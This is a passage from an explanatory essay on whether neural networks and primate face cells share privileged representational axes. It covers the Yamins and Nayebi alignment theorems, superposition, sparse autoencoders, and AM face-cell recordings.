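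Units that follow the third coordinate resemble axis cells, while units that respond to one point resemble exemplar cells. The same architecture with the same labels can produce either code, depending on one distance in the data. Jarvis and colleagues attributed the change to how fast the network learns each solution. Whittington and Dorrell show that the energy each solution uses also predicts it.

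It is unclear how far this explains face cells. Whittington and Dorrell base most of their argument on the hippocampus and prefrontal cortex, and say that vision needs much more work because researchers often don't know what task the visual system is solving.

### Why separate networks might converge

Yamins and Nayebi argue that the harder a task is, the fewer ways a network of a given size can solve it, an inverse relationship they call contravariance. They therefore expect networks that succeed at hard tasks to resemble each other. Their theorems connect two levels of resemblance. Two networks are weakly aligned at a layer if an affine map, which takes weighted sums and adds constants, turns one network's responses into the other's. They are strongly aligned if their units match one to one, apart from order and scale.

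Weak alignment does not generally imply strong alignment, as the rotation example shows. But Yamins and Nayebi prove that weak alignment at two adjacent layers with a nonlinearity between them does imply strong alignment. This is because a ReLU has a kink where its input crosses zero. In the two-unit example, the original pair has kinks where eye distance and face width cross their averages, and the rotated pair has kinks along two other lines. An affine map cannot remove a kink or move it to different faces. If the next layers of both networks are still affinely related, their kinks must occur at the same places, so their units must follow the same directions.

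The theorem covers only units that the network uses. A unit counts as used if its input crosses zero for some of the images and the next layer gives it a nonzero weight. Let d be the number of units in the layer and m the smallest number of used units with which a network of that design can solve the task to a given accuracy. Then

share of matched units ≥ m/d

If the layer has 500 units and the task requires at least 400, at least 80 percent of the units must match. If 25 are enough, the theorem guarantees a match for only 5 percent.

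A further theorem assumes weak alignment only at the final layer. If neither network has redundant units, strong alignment spreads backwards through the earlier layers, except for a set of weights with zero volume in the space of possible weights. Yamins and Nayebi call this zippering, after a pattern in networks trained from different random starts. These networks are very similar before each nonlinearity, differ more after it, and become more similar again at the next layer.

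The theorems' assumptions are demanding. Nobody knows how close trained networks come to having no redundant units, and brains may be further from it. In Bird's photograph network, for example, several special directions responded to much the same scenes. Yamins and Nayebi argue that real tasks probably need a fair share of a layer's units, because larger language models keep improving, but they have not measured m for any network. Training might also favour the rare exceptions. The theorems date from August 2026. Yamins and Nayebi say that ChatGPT-5.5-Pro suggested some key steps in the zippering proofs, which they verified.

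The linear resemblance between networks and the brain is also much weaker than the exact theorems assume. Kostousov, Kaushik and Laschowski (2026), in *Bidirectional Representational Alignment Between Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, used recordings from 168 sites in macaque inferotemporal cortex to predict the units of a network given the same 3,200 images. The recordings explained only 12 percent of the variance in the units. Changing how the network's variance was distributed across dimensions raised this to 29 percent, but made predictions of the recordings from the units somewhat worse. So few sites cannot capture everything the region encodes, but the results leave open the possibility that many network units have no counterpart in the brain.

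Present linear fits are only partial, so two models can do equally well in regression and still differ in how well their units match, as Khosla and Williams found in an fMRI comparison. Yamins and Nayebi suggest that their results make the search for the right measure of similarity "a bit moot", which would follow if linear fits were nearly perfect.

Some parts of a network may have no privileged basis. In a transformer, each block adds its output to a running total called the residual stream, and no nonlinearity acts on the stream unit by unit. Yamins and Nayebi prove that strong alignment can arise inside the blocks but not in the stream. They think this explains why another group, which compared the units of vision transformers, found little evidence of shared axes.

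### More features than units

Features can also miss the unit directions because there are too many of them. A layer with two units can give at most two features a unit each. It can still represent three features if it spaces their directions evenly, 120 degrees apart:

feature 1: (1, 0)

feature 2: (−0.5, 0.87)

feature 3: (−0.5, −0.87)

To read a feature, the next layer projects the activity onto that feature's direction and sets negative results to zero:

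| Active features | Activity of the two units | Readings for features 1, 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 2 | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 |

The network recovers a feature perfectly when it is the only one active. Two active features interfere with each other, and three cancel out. The arrangement is therefore useful only if features are sparse, meaning that few are active at once. Elhage and colleagues called this arrangement superposition in *Toy models of superposition* (2022). In the example, the second unit responds to features 2 and 3 with opposite signs, so it doesn't correspond to any single feature.

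Researchers use sparse autoencoders to recover such features. A beta-VAE compresses images into a few numbers, whereas a sparse autoencoder expands a layer's activity into many more latent units than the layer has. It is trained to reconstruct that activity accurately, with a penalty on latent activity, so only a few latent units are active for each input. If superposition is present and the training works, each latent unit corresponds to one feature's direction, whether or not that direction lines up with one of the layer's own units. The method relies on the features being sparse, but it will return a set of directions even for a layer without sparse features. Limits on identifying factors from unlabelled data apply here too.

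Superposition can also hide a resemblance between networks. Suppose a second network has the same three features, but rotated by 45 degrees relative to its units. If both networks are given three images that each contain one feature, the best one-to-one matching of their units gives an average correlation of 0.71, while matching their features gives 1. *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment* (2025), as its title indicates, makes this case for separating features before comparing representations. *Sparse components distinguish visual pathways & their alignment to neural networks* (2025) used sparse components to compare visual pathways with networks.

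Superposition and a privileged basis can coexist. The nonlinearity tends to align features with single units, but the shortage of units forces some features out of alignment. A network can therefore have some units that respond to one feature each and others that respond to several unrelated ones.

AM probably has enough neurons for the features that distinguish neutral faces, since even a small patch of cortex contains many thousands. But its cells also respond to lighting, respond differently to familiar faces, and fire to some extent to other objects. Nobody has counted the features that AM has to represent, so it is unknown how much it needs to superpose them.

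### What face cells suggest about networks

In *The Code for Facial Identity in the Primate Brain*, Chang and Tsao ran PCA on the preferred axes of the AM cells that preferred appearance and found 47 components larger than chance would produce. If every cell followed one of the 11 factors that the illustrated beta-VAE learned, and each factor corresponded to one direction in face space, the axes would have spanned only 11 dimensions. The cells could still follow one factor each if there were many more factors than that network found, but they could equally follow mixtures.

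The evidence from AM therefore supports two expectations about networks, to different degrees. The first is that a layer can represent features of faces as directions in its activation space, so that a weighted sum of units recovers each feature. Both the AM recordings and the face-identification network support this, and it holds however that space is rotated. This gives researchers a reason to look for features using linear readouts, but it doesn't guarantee that every feature can be read out linearly.

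Only a minority of AM neurons support the other expectation, that a single unit will carry a single meaningful feature. It is most plausible for layers that share the relevant conditions with those neurons: a nonlinearity that acts on each unit separately, a pressure to keep activity low, and enough units for the features. The training images should also include unusual combinations of features, or one unit may come to carry several that always occur together. Even under these conditions, rotating the layer's responses should make the units match the features less well.

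Comparing animals with each other could set a standard for how good a match to expect. In *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test*, Feather, Khosla and colleagues (2025) propose that a model should resemble a brain as closely as one brain resembles another, by the strictest comparison that suits the question. Higgins, Chang and colleagues instead compared the beta-VAEs with random subsets of the same AM neurons. Matching one monkey's AM neurons to the other's would show whether their preferred axes recur across animals, as the unit directions of separately trained networks seem to do. If they don't, there is little reason to expect a network unit to share its axis with a particular neuron.
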